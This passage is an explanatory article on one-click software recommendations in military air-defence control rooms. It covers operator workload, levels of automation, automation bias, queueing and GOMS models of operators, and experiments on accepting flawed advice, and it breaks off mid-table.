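# One-click recommendations and operator workload in military control rooms

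## The operator, the console and the one-click recommendation

In an air-defence control room, a military team watches a stretch of sky and decides which aircraft or missiles to shoot at. The room may be a compartment in a warship, a shelter on the back of a truck or a hall at a headquarters. The team sits at consoles and works from a picture that software assembles from radar and other reports. Teams in targeting rooms do related work against people, vehicles and buildings on the ground.

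By the end of the 1970s, the US Army's Missile Minder system could already recommend which air-defence unit should take on which threat, according to *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005). A one-click recommendation is a modern form of such advice, in which the software proposes a single action that the operator can accept with one input, such as a click or a key press. It should lower the operator's workload, meaning the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. It also makes it very easy to skip validation, which means checking a recommendation against other evidence before accepting it.

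### One aircraft, from radar echo to engagement order

If radar finds an aircraft 60 nautical miles from a defended harbour, flying towards it at 500 knots, the aircraft will arrive in a little over seven minutes. Several people and programs have to deal with it in that time. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes who does what in a ground-based system of the South African type. Other forces divide the jobs differently, though the steps are much the same.

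First, a radar, with or without an operator, detects an object by receiving an echo from it. Software then combines successive echoes and reports from other sensors into a track, which is the system's record of one detected object, with its position, movement and assigned identity. An operator called the air picture manager maintains the tracks, filters them and can correct what the software has done.

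The next step is to identify the aircraft. An "identification friend or foe" device sends out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Bode and Watts (2021) explain in *Meaning-less Human Control*, their study of 28 air-defence systems, that the system also compares the aircraft's path with the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft and with the zones in which the system may engage. The track then gets a label such as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. In Roux and van Vuuren's scheme, the threat software takes in only aircraft labelled hostile, near hostile or unknown, so an attacker with any other label never reaches the threat list.

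Threat assessment involves judging both the aircraft's capability to do harm and its intent to do so. Capability is fairly easy to judge from the type of aircraft, its weapons and its distance, but intent has to be inferred from indirect signs, such as heading, altitude, manoeuvres and fire-control radar emissions.

Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise a series of studies of how US Navy personnel with air-defence experience at sea made this judgement themselves. The researchers found 18 cues, of which a person typically used between 6 and 13. Six mattered most: the aircraft's origin, its response to the identification query, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a civil air route and radar emissions. Participants first guessed the kind of aircraft, then compared each cue with what they expected of that kind. When a cue didn't fit, they explained the mismatch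 in about 36% of cases. The researchers found no sign that anyone abandoned the initial guess, although a mismatch in one of the most important cues was likely to change the threat rating. Unaided operators didn't check everything either, so it would be unfair to expect exhaustive checking from operators who are given a recommendation.

The researchers used these findings to build a program that rates each track from 1 to 7. In coastal waters, for instance, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The program's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people, which was within the range of disagreement among those experts.

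The next step is to choose a weapon. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* describes software that gives each aircraft a threat value in real time and uses these values to propose engagements. If an aircraft has threat value V and a weapon has probability p of destroying it, the average threat remaining after one shot is V × (1 − p). The program looks for a pairing of weapons with aircraft that makes the total remaining threat small. Roux and van Vuuren note that this problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so practical programs take shortcuts.

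The shortcut can change the recommendation. Suppose aircraft A has value 7 and aircraft B has value 6. Launcher 1 has a 0.8 chance of stopping A and a 0.7 chance of stopping B, while launcher 2 has a 0.7 chance against A and only 0.2 against B. A program that works threat by threat assigns the better launcher to A, the more dangerous aircraft, and the other launcher to B. The remaining threat is 7 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.2. A program that considers both aircraft together swaps the launchers and reduces the remaining threat to 7 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.9. Both rules are sensible, but they produce different recommendations from the same air picture. Real problems are more complicated. *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence* (Lötter and van Vuuren, 2016) proposes a model for the fire control officer that optimises three objectives at once.

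The decision to engage comes last. In the South African arrangement, the fire control operator makes this decision. This operator is the main user of the threat and weapon software and may also override the air picture manager. Under the doctrine there, a proposed engagement can go ahead only if the fire control operator manually sends an engagement order to the weapon. Separate crews at the launchers or guns then carry out the order.

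### What lies behind the click

By the time a recommendation appears, software has merged echoes into tracks, attached identities, left out the tracks it classes as harmless, ranked the rest and matched them with weapons. Some systems also thin out the display. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues tested this with 27 experienced US Navy users in a simulated air-defence task, using an algorithm that continuously rated the aircraft and decluttered the less threatening ones. All this makes the picture readable, but it also means that the operator judges a recommendation against a picture that software has already edited, partly by the same criteria it used to make the recommendation.

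The design determines how much of the reasoning the operator sees. Liebhaber and Feher's prototype offers two levels of detail. When the operator selects a track, a small window shows its number, aircraft type, bearing and threat-rating history. An expanded version lists all the cues in order of importance, with the raw values in the middle, bars on the left for evidence that raises the rating and bars on the right for evidence that lowers it. The rating itself appears as High, Medium or Low because air-defence officers felt that a number implied more precision than the judgement had. A separate list ranks the tracks from most to least threatening.

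In such a design, the operator needs one more step to reach the evidence than to reach the proposal. The evidence panel is meant to show the cues that the algorithm used. An operator reading it can see that the program gave too much weight to speed, but not that it confused two aircraft, because the panel would then show the wrong aircraft's speed too. To catch that mistake, the operator needs a source outside the chain, perhaps a radio call, a civil flight schedule or a colleague with a different sensor. In *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, Irandoust and Benaskeur suggest another use for the program's intermediate results. Their system would build arguments for the operator from what it gathered while working out whether a target can be engaged. These arguments make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they are still based on the same tracks.

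The effect of a click also varies. It may accept a target's identification, reserve a weapon or send the order to fire. In targeting rooms that use software like the US military's Maven Smart System, it may only pass a proposed target to the next person. An operator who sends an engagement order on a recommendation also accepts every judgement that led to it, including those no human made.

### Approving, vetoing and choosing from a list

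The last part of a one-click recommendation is what happens if nobody clicks. Researchers usually place this on a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale responded to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and its inventors never meant it as a guide to design. The left-hand columns below paraphrase a later version, which Hawley and colleagues adapt from a 1992 book by Sheridan. The right-hand column follows from the definitions.

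| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of actions | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one action | No action |
| 5 | Suggests one action and carries it out if the operator approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
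| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program so determines | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the operator | The action goes ahead |

A one-click recommendation in the strict sense sits at level 5, usually called management by consent, where the system acts only if the operator approves. At level 6, management by exception, the system acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. The two screens might look almost identical, with one proposal and one button, but a distracted operator causes a missed engagement under management by consent and an unexamined one under management by exception. Which is worse depends on what the track turns out to be. Some weapons, such as the American Patriot and Aegis systems,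 can switch between the two rules by changing operating mode.

Bode and Watts doubt that the distinction holds in practice. They argue that when a system runs at machine speed, approval becomes in effect a veto with a time limit. This seems right about deliberation, since an operator with ten seconds to decide has the same time to think under either rule. It is wrong about the default, because under a consent rule the weapon does not fire if the operator does nothing. The common phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are of little help here. Bode and Watts themselves classify human approval of a machine-selected target as "on the loop" in one place and approval of weapon release as "in the loop" in another.

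Choosing from a list (levels 2 and 3) calls for comparing options. When there is only one feasible plan, as Roux and van Vuuren point out, the operator only has to decide whether to execute it. But if the software ranks the options and the operator always takes the top one without comparing them, level 3 becomes very close to level 5.

A single level of automation also describes a whole room badly. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes types of automation as well as levels, so a system can have a high level for sorting information and a low level for action. For example, a room may require a click for every shot (level 5) while its display software hides tracks without anyone's approval (level 7 or above).

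### Attention, situation awareness and two ways to go wrong

Attention means directing mental capacity to some things at the expense of others, and an air-defence operator has many things to attend to. According to Liebhaber and Feher, a typical warship's combat information centre has more than 20 consoles and up to eight display formats, and its staff listen to voice messages and prepare reports while they watch the aircraft. At the time of the study, staff still wrote some critical data on whiteboards and notepads.

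Having too little to do is also a problem. Hawley and colleagues cite research which found that even motivated people struggle to maintain vigilance, the ability to keep watching a source on which little happens, for more than about half an hour. Lowering the workload is therefore not always an improvement, because below some point the operator stops noticing things.

Situation awareness is knowing what is present, what it means and what it will probably do next. For the aircraft above, the operator would know that the track exists, that it is probably a strike aircraft and that it will come within weapon range in four minutes. Roux and van Vuuren cite research by the engineer Mica Endsley that found situation awareness to be partly independent of workload, so reducing an operator's workload may not leave them better informed. An operator who used to work out the engagement by hand learned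 about the aircraft while doing so.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An operator makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, for example by firing at an airliner that the software has labelled hostile. An operator makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it, for example when an attacking aircraft is labelled friendly. Either error can lead to fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. With an omission error, this can happen if the system fails to flag a wrong identity.

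People also err in the other direction. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of correct machine advice, and in air defence it can mean that a missile gets through. Past failures contribute to it. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which trust recovered only slowly after an automatic system had failed. Correcting one tendency without worsening the other is difficult, because a warning that makes operators more suspicious will probably make them reject some good advice along with the bad. The acceptance rate alone is not enough to detect either tendency. An operator who accepts 95% of proposals is doing very well if the other 5% are the only wrong ones.

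### How researchers measure workload

The most common instrument is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which operators rate six aspects of workload after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes weighting them by which aspects operators say mattered more. The questionnaire is cheap and doesn't disturb the task. But it relies on memory, and a single score can hide a frantic minute in a quiet hour. Replacing a string of keystrokes with a click may also lower the score by reducing physical demand, even if mental demand stays the same.

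A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The operator does the main job while also, for example, pressing a key at every tone. Slower or missed responses suggest that the main job is using more capacity. However, the extra task adds to the workload, and operators may give up on one task to protect the other. A listening task can also miss strain that is mainly visual.

Eye tracking records where the operator looks, for how long and in what order. This is valuable for validation because an operator who never looked at the evidence can't have read it, though people can also look at a number without taking it in. Pupil size can indicate mental effort, since pupils widen slightly when people think hard. But they respond far more strongly to light, and also respond to excitement and fatigue, so a brighter display or a frightening scenario can mask the effect.

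Situation awareness needs its own measures. In one widely used method, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator where the aircraft are and what they are about to do. The answers can be scored as right or wrong, but the method interrupts the task and relies on memory, so an operator who sensibly looks details up on the display rather than memorizing them may score poorly. Asking operators to rate their own awareness avoids the interruption, but those who have missed an aircraft don't know to lower their rating.

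### Where the freed capacity goes

The argument for one-click recommendations is that they save operators time. Terma's *Used by Allies, Verified by Reality*, a sales page from a defence company, says that automating the tedious work of data collection, processing and resource allocation gives operators more time to react. This is partly sound ergonomics, because typing a long command does not help an operator check an identity. Hawley and colleagues themselves advise designers to keep the routine actions left to people as simple as possible, and give a point-and-click operation as their example.

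The single click removes physical effort and the recommendation behind it removes planning effort, but the operator won't necessarily use the freed capacity for validation. Hawley and colleagues observe that operators of automated systems often have less to do from moment to moment but more status indications to watch. Automation also lets one person handle more threats, so a commander may fill the freed capacity by assigning more tracks. The capacity may also go unused. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

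Workload scores can't show whether an operator properly checks a recommendation before accepting it. Suppose that planning an engagement by hand takes 40 seconds and validating it takes another 20. Given a recommendation, a careful operator skips the planning and spends 20 seconds on validation, while a careless one clicks after two seconds. Both have less work than before, and the careless operator will probably report the lower workload. As long as the software is right, they also get identical results. To tell them apart, a researcher has to plant wrong recommendations among the right ones, then record what each operator looked at before clicking and how many of the wrong ones they accepted.

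## What theory and simulated operators predict about workload

An operator who gets a one-click recommendation has to judge a plan instead of producing one. Long before such buttons became common, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people would judge plans well. Some of these reasons concern attention, and others concern speed, because recommendations can arrive faster than anyone can check them.

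### From planning to validation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide the handling of information into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can help at any of them. In an air-defence room, it can turn radar echoes into tracks, rate how threatening each track is, propose that a certain launcher engage a certain aircraft, and compose and send the order. A one-click recommendation automates the choice of action and reduces the operator's part in carrying it out to a single input.

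If the software stops after the analysis, the operator still has to work out an action and usually sees some of the evidence while doing so. If the software also chooses the action, the operator sees the choice first, and looking at the evidence becomes a separate task that can be skipped without stopping the process. A planner can stop at the first action that works, but someone validating a proposal has to look for a reason it might be wrong, and that reason could lie in any of the earlier stages.

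The Multi-Modal Watchstation was an experimental US Navy console with several screens, touch input and speech, meant to let smaller crews run a warship's air defence. Osga (2003), in *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations*, describes the console's central theme as moving people from preparing orders and messages by hand to supervising and reviewing drafts. Osga expected this to leave them more capacity for planning and strategy, which were hard to automate. That is plausible if reviewing a draft takes much less effort than writing one, which depends on how thorough the review is.

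Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed judging a design first not only by workload but also by its effects on situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the software's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

### Why operators may stop checking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the machine and do the parts they cannot automate. Monitoring gives people little practice, so their skills fade. Yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need those skills most.

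Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the operator cannot follow its working in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This seems right for weapon assignment, since no operator can confirm in a few seconds that software has found the best pairing of eight launchers with twenty aircraft. It applies less to inputs such as an aircraft's identity, which the operator may be able to check against an outside source.

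A related worry is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching automation are slow to notice that it has gone wrong and slow to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, attribute this to lower vigilance, changes in feedback, and passive processing, meaning that people absorb less from information they only read than from information they have to use. Management by consent might help a little with vigilance, because the operator has to respond to each recommendation, but it doesn't obviously help with passive processing.

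*Operator Centered Design of Ship Systems* (Chipman and Kieras, 2004) describes a computer model that suggests why people perform worse when they take a task back from software. In a simplified cockpit task built by James Ballas of the Naval Research Laboratory, people tracked one target and classified others. They classified worse than usual when they resumed the job after software had done it for a while. According to the model, people doing both jobs by hand notice new targets in their peripheral vision while tracking, and keep a mental list of what to classify next. They stop keeping the list when software does the classifying, so they have to catch up when they resume. An operator who has spent an hour accepting recommendations may also have no such list.

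Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain complacency mainly through attention. When an operator has several tasks and the software has been right for a long time, checking it seems to bring little benefit, while a radio call clearly needs an answer. The operator's attention therefore drifts away from the software. Each acceptance that causes no visible trouble strengthens the habit, and an operator who doesn't check won't discover most of the mistakes that get through. If this explanation is right, complacency should be strongest when other tasks compete for attention and weak when watching the software is the only job. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that experts are susceptible and that simple practice does not cure it. Only experiments can show how large the resulting automation bias is.

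Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove an operator was complacent. Someone who divides attention perfectly among many sources will still be looking elsewhere when some failures occur. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that this one looked less often. The same reasoning applies to one-click recommendations, because even an ideal operator may not have time to check them all.

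### An illustrative half-hour at the console

Consider a hypothetical control room where 200 recommendations arrive over about 33 minutes, one every 10 seconds, and ten of them are wrong. A proper check takes 20 seconds, so even an operator who does nothing else can check at most half. If the operator chooses which to check at random, they will check about five of the wrong ones. A check catches 80% of errors, so the operator catches four of these and misses one. The other five are accepted unchecked, so six wrong recommendations go through.

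If a better evidence display cuts the check to 10 seconds, the operator can check every recommendation. The operator then catches eight wrong ones and accepts two.

Checking can also lead the operator to reject correct recommendations. If the operator rejects 5% of them, the number wrongly rejected rises from about 5 to about 10 when the number of correct recommendations doubles from 95 to 190.

| | 20-second check | 10-second check |
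|---|---|---|
| Recommendations checked | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong ones caught | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong ones accepted | 6 | 2 |
| Correct ones rejected | about 5 | about 10 |

The faster check therefore prevents four wrong acceptances but causes about five wrong rejections. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the recommendations are for. It is a large improvement if a wrong acceptance means shooting down an airliner and a wrong rejection means a second look half a minute later, but it might not be one if a wrong rejection lets a missile through.

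In general, let N be the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong, a the time between arrivals and v the time a check takes. Let d be the share of errors that a check catches and f the share of correct recommendations that it wrongly rejects. If the operator accepts whatever goes unchecked, then:

- share checked: s = a / v, or 1 if a is larger than v
- wrong recommendations accepted: N × e × (1 − s × d)
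- correct recommendations rejected: N × (1 − e) × s × f

These formulas leave out the time it takes to accept or reject a recommendation. If each one takes c seconds, the share checked becomes s = (a − c) / v, again up to a maximum of 1. With a one-second click and a 20-second check, the operator can check 45% of recommendations and accepts 6.4 wrong ones on average. Halving the click time to half a second reduces this to 6.2, while halving the check time to 10 seconds, with the click still at one second, reduces it to 2.8.

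Making the click faster saves little because it takes up only a small part of the 10 seconds available, whereas the share of recommendations the operator can check is the remaining time divided by the time each check takes. If accepting a recommendation used to take eight seconds of typing, the operator could check only 10% and accepted 9.2 wrong ones. Replacing that typing with a one-second click is a real improvement, provided that the operator spends the seven seconds saved on checking.

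Only the ratio of check time to the time between arrivals matters, so giving half of the recommendations to a second operator has the same effect as the faster display. But if a commander sees that checks now take 10 seconds and assigns the operator twice as many tracks, the operator again checks only half of the recommendations, and 12 of 20 wrong ones go through.

Choosing what to check also helps. If an operator has time to check only half the recommendations but can tell which ones look doubtful, so that eight of the ten wrong ones fall in the checked half, the operator accepts 3.6 wrong ones instead of 6. For some rooms, a reliable warning that a recommendation is doubtful might be easier to build than a display that halves the checking time.

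### When recommendations arrive in bursts

The recommendations in the example arrive at regular intervals, which makes the operator's job easier. In *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, DiVita, Morris and Osga (2005) treat the operator like a help desk clerk working through a queue of tasks recommended by the software. The load on the operator is the rate at which tasks arrive divided by the rate at which the operator can finish them. If a recommendation arrives every 10 seconds and takes 20 seconds to check, the load is 2 and the queue grows for as long as the recommendations keep coming. If each check takes 10 seconds, the load is exactly 1, which is just manageable when arrivals and checking times are regular. If they vary at random, the average wait has no upper limit.

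In the simplest queueing model, where tasks arrive at an average rate of λ per second and the operator can complete μ per second, a task takes an average of 1 / (μ − λ) seconds from appearing to being finished. If a task arrives every 10 seconds on average and checking it takes an average of 8 seconds, that comes to 40 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 500 knots covers more than five nautical miles. If the average check takes 5 seconds, the total falls to 10 seconds. An operator therefore needs a good deal of spare time to check everything without long delays.

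DiVita and colleagues add that operators do other things when the queue is empty, such as studying the tactical map. Queueing theorists call this a vacation. If the average vacation lasts 15 seconds, tasks take 15 seconds longer on average, because a new one may have to wait until the operator returns. But time spent on the map may allow the operator to recognise a bad recommendation later.

They report that the queueing model predicted operator performance effectively, but they were less sure of its assumption that tasks arrive at a constant average rate, because the rate varied during their scenarios. The formulas, like workload scores, don't measure whether anyone checked the recommendation. An operator who clicks after two seconds has a load of 0.2 and hardly any queue, and clicking without reading is the easiest way to clear a backlog in a busy room.

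### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose the software improves, so that only one of the 200 recommendations is wrong instead of ten. Each check still takes 20 seconds but is a tenth as likely to catch an error. At the 80% catch rate, an operator now makes 250 checks on average for each error caught, up from 25, and the time spent per error caught rises from a little over eight minutes to about 83.

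A lower error rate also changes what operators experience. The chance of seeing 100 recommendations in a row without an error is about 0.6% when 5% are wrong and about 61% when 0.5% are wrong. At the lower rate, many operators will finish a shift having seen only good advice, and they can reasonably conclude that the advice is good.

An operator's doubts also become less reliable as errors become rarer. If the operator checks all 200 recommendations and ten are wrong, about 8 of the 17 or 18 rejections are justified. If only one is wrong, fewer than 1 in 10 rejections are justified. An operator who later learns that nearly every rejection was a mistake will probably become more reluctant to reject.

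Even a perfectly rational operator would catch a smaller share of wrong recommendations as they became rarer. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of decisions on uncertain evidence, gives the threshold for rejecting a recommendation. If a fraction e of recommendations are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the operator should reject only when the evidence is at least (1 − e) / e times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a correct one. This ratio is 19 when 5% of recommendations are wrong and 199 when 0.5% are. Some evidence that justifies rejection at the 5% error rate is therefore too weak at 0.5%, so the catch rate falls below 80% even if the operator is just as diligent. If accepting a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a correct one, the required ratio is lower, but it still rises as errors get rarer.

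The improved software is still safer than the old software. An operator who accepts all of its recommendations lets one wrong one through, while an operator who spends 10 seconds checking each recommendation from the old software lets two through. But human checking adds less protection than one would expect from the share of errors operators catch in a test where errors are common.

### Timing the click

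Researchers can simulate an operator's actions in more detail with GOMS, which stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. In GOMS, an "operator" is an elementary action such as a keystroke, rather than a person. The researcher lists the user's goals, the actions the interface allows, the sequences of actions that achieve each goal, and the rules for choosing between sequences. The researcher can then add up standard times for the actions to predict how long the task will take, before anyone has built the console.

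*Open Systems Advanced Workstation Transition Report* (Ko, 2000) gives typical values from a related Navy console project. Pointing with a mouse takes 1.1 seconds and clicking takes 0.2, with a further 0.4 if the hand has to move to the mouse first. There is a 5% chance that the user has lost the pointer and needs 1.35 seconds to find it. On a touch screen, pointing takes 0.88 seconds and touching takes 0.2. If the hand is already on the mouse, the touch screen saves about 0.3 seconds on average. With 20-second checks, as in the illustrative half-hour, this would prevent about one wrong acceptance every eight or nine half-hours.

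Ko's project simulated the planning and control of missile strikes with mouse, touch and voice input. The simulation assigned a fixed estimated time to reading and deciding, so any difference between designs came from the input method. In one scripted sequence, a missile fails, the system recommends a remedy, and the operator accepts it and then always answers yes in a confirmation window. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing a mouse with a touch screen, but they mean the model can't be used to test whether easier input leads people to read less. Ko presented the results only as examples of possible output, because the project had not validated the model and many of its settings were arbitrary first choices.

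GOMS can be very useful for the simple question of whether a procedure fits into the time available. Chipman and Kieras recount that Osga used it to analyse a proposed launch system for the Tomahawk cruise missile and predicted that launching would take too long. The customer did not like the result and had the system built anyway, and years later it failed its acceptance test.

### A simulated air-defence team

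The most relevant simulations are of the Multi-Modal Watchstation. Kieras and Santoro's *Computational GOMS Modeling of a Complex Team Task* simulates each crew member with a GOMS program that reads a simulated display, moves a simulated mouse and communicates with the others over an intercom. To examine an aircraft, the program points at its symbol, clicks, waits for a table of data and applies rules supplied by naval experts, such as querying an aircraft that comes within 60 miles of the ship. The scenario lasts about an hour and a half and contains 70 tracks and about 650 events, such as changes of course.

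In *A Comparison of Air Defense Warfare Task Performance*, Santoro and Kieras (2005) ran such teams with and without a task manager. This software monitored every track, applied the experts' rules and put an icon on a list whenever something needed doing. Selecting the icon brought up the aircraft's data and a prepared message, which the operator could send with a click. Without the task manager, the crew had to search the display for aircraft that needed attention. Trials with human crews had left the benefit unclear, because experienced teams imposed their usual command hierarchy on the new system.

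The results concern the crew member who sends queries and warnings to aircraft. In the experts' solution to the scenario, this crew member queries 12 tracks and warns 10. Delay is the time from when an action was due in that solution until the simulated operator took it.

| Simulated team | Queries sent | Queries on time | Query delay | Warnings sent | Warnings on time | Warning delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
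| No task manager, independent, best possible search | 75% | 58% | 423 s | 100% | 100% | 164 s |
| No task manager, cooperating, ordinary search | 67% | 58% | 367 s | 90% | 100% | 189 s |
| Task manager, independent | 100% | 75% | 237 s | 100% | 90% | 117 s |
| Task manager, sends only when ordered | 100% | 75% | 284 s | 100% | 50% | 185 s |

(The second row's 100% for warnings on time can't be a share of all ten, since that team sent only nine. It is presumably a share of those sent.)

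With the task manager, the simulated operator sent every query and warning. Averaged over the teams, delays fell by 34% for queries and 14% for warnings. The first team without a task manager missed a quarter of the queries. It is a demanding comparison because its members noticed important events on the display while busy with something else, which real people often fail to do.

The independent team with the task manager sent its queries about three minutes sooner than that first team. A click takes little more than a second, so improving it could not have saved that much time. Most of the benefit probably came from the software finding the tasks, so the operator no longer had to search 70 tracks for them.

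On-time warnings got worse, though. Santoro and Kieras think this is because the task manager listed tasks in the order they arose and the simulated operator followed that order. Without the list, the operator had looked at the closest aircraft first. The software thus replaced a sensible human priority with a poorer one that nobody had chosen for its merits. A list that puts urgent tasks first should help, but the other tasks would wait longer. By the formulas of DiVita and colleagues, if urgent tasks make up a load of 0.2 and routine tasks 0.6, the routine tasks wait five times as long as the urgent ones.

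The last row is relevant to validation by a second person, because the air warfare coordinator selected and confirmed each task before ordering the operator to carry it out. This added 47 seconds to the average query and 68 seconds to the average warning, and half of the warnings were late. The coordinator had other duties, so a dedicated checker might well be faster.

### How the simulated operators checked

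Santoro and Kieras programmed the simulated operator to evaluate the threat completely before every query or warning. This included reading the data for and against the action, the rules of engagement and what was known about the opposing forces. It is encouraging that the operator completed every task even with these checks.

However, the experts' solution called for only 22 queries and warnings in about 90 minutes, or one every four minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a room where recommendations arrive every 10 seconds. Even at this slow pace, the average query went out almost four minutes late. Santoro and Kieras left a fuller explanation of the results to later work.

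The recommendations also contained almost no errors for the simulated operators to catch, because the task manager applied the experts' rules and the researchers scored the team against the experts' solution. The consoles received their data directly from the scenario file, without the mistaken identities that real sensors and software can produce. The simulation measures how long checking takes but not how many errors it catches, and it does not model boredom or growing trust in the list.

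Human crews may not have kept the same timetable either. Kieras and Santoro compared an earlier model with human teams and found that it predicted several kinds of action to within about 10%. For queries and reports of new tracks it was off by 33 to 46%, because the human teams acted much later than the model. They could not tell whether the experts' rules, the teams or the experiment was at fault. The teams might have been checking more carefully than the rules required, or looking at something else. Kieras and Santoro concluded that collecting enough data to validate such a model properly would be so expensive that it would never happen, and suggested having experts criticise its behaviour instead. Experts can say whether a simulated operator follows the correct procedure, but that doesn't show that tired people at a console will follow it too.

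Researchers can deal with this uncertainty by simulating two extremes. Chipman and Kieras describe how researchers model the fastest possible way to meet a task's requirements and the slowest reasonable way, and expect real people to fall in between. In the cockpit task and several others, people came out somewhat closer to the fast end. Chipman and Kieras recommend designing a system so that even the slow way is fast enough. For a one-click recommendation, the slow way would include a full check of every proposal. But the fast way includes only what the task requires, so if the software accepts a click without a check, the fastest simulated operator would skip the check.

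## Laboratory experiments on accepting and rejecting recommendations

The calculations so far rest on assumptions about how often an operator checks a recommendation and how many errors a check catches. Experiments can measure both. A researcher builds a simplified task, deliberately makes some of the software's advice wrong, and compares people who get the advice with people who don't. If the researcher assigns the advice at random, a large difference between the groups very probably comes from the advice rather than from the kind of person who likes using it.

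### Choosing a missile from a ranked list

The experiment closest to a targeting room concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. When an unexpected target appears during a strike, such as an air-defence launcher that has just begun transmitting, the operator has to choose which of as many as 128 missiles to divert. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, split this choice into two parts. They had the software find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because that step follows fixed rules. Choosing the best of those missiles is harder to automate, because the operator may have information the software lacks, for example that an intelligence agency expects another target soon.

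To see whether software should help with the second part, they tested 64 undergraduates from a systems engineering class. The students had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz that six others failed. Each student then solved two problems on paper. A printed table showed which missiles could reach the new target and how much time was left to decide on each. The student circled one while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch. In one of the two problems, the table also ranked the three feasible missiles with shaded circles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. Half of the students who saw a ranking also had intelligence that was left out of the ranking and made its top choice wrong.

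Students decided significantly faster with the ranking than without it. Their overall accuracy, counting both right and wrong rankings, did not differ significantly from their accuracy without a ranking (p = 0.222, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 22% of the time). But they were significantly less accurate when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain give a bar chart but no error rates, so it is hard to judge how much less accurate they were.

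Students given a wrong ranking took no longer to decide than students given a right one. Someone who notices that the intelligence contradicts the ranking would normally need a little time to resolve the conflict, so many of the students may not have noticed it.

The students with a wrong ranking had an extra piece of intelligence to take into account, which made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain describe no group that solved this harder problem without a ranking, so bad advice may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. Their statistical test is also meant for pairs of answers from the same person, whereas the right and wrong rankings went to different students. They say the accuracy results "do not establish cause and effect", although they think the results point to automation bias.

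They left the ranking out of the next prototype but kept the software that finds feasible missiles. This was a cautious choice for a weapon that had no experienced operators yet, and they planned to reconsider it after further tests. It meant losing the faster decisions, which could matter a good deal when operators have only a few minutes to divert a missile that can reach the target.

### Following the aid when the instruments disagree

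*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with a better comparison group. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half had a monitoring aid, which announced these events in a corner of the screen and recommended a response.

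The experiment contained 100 events in eight trials of just over eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It gave no output for six, and for another six it recommended a response that conflicted with the instruments. Participants with the aid knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the map and gauges were always right.

When the aid stayed silent, participants who had it missed 2.44 of the six events on average, or 41%. Participants without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six events, or 3%. Both groups had the same instruments, so general inattention can't explain the difference. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong recommendations, or 65%. Nearly half followed at least five, and only one person followed none.

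Participants could check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen, at an instrument they knew to be right. In the illustrative half-hour at the console, operators skipped checks because each one took 20 seconds. Here participants skipped checks that took almost no effort, or made them and followed the aid anyway. The joystick task competed for their attention the whole time, and Parasuraman and Manzey would expect complacency under that condition.

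The aid nevertheless improved performance overall. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses by what the aid did. The last two rows before the total are calculated from the error counts above, and the unaided group is counted as making no errors on wrong recommendations because it never received any.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
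|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
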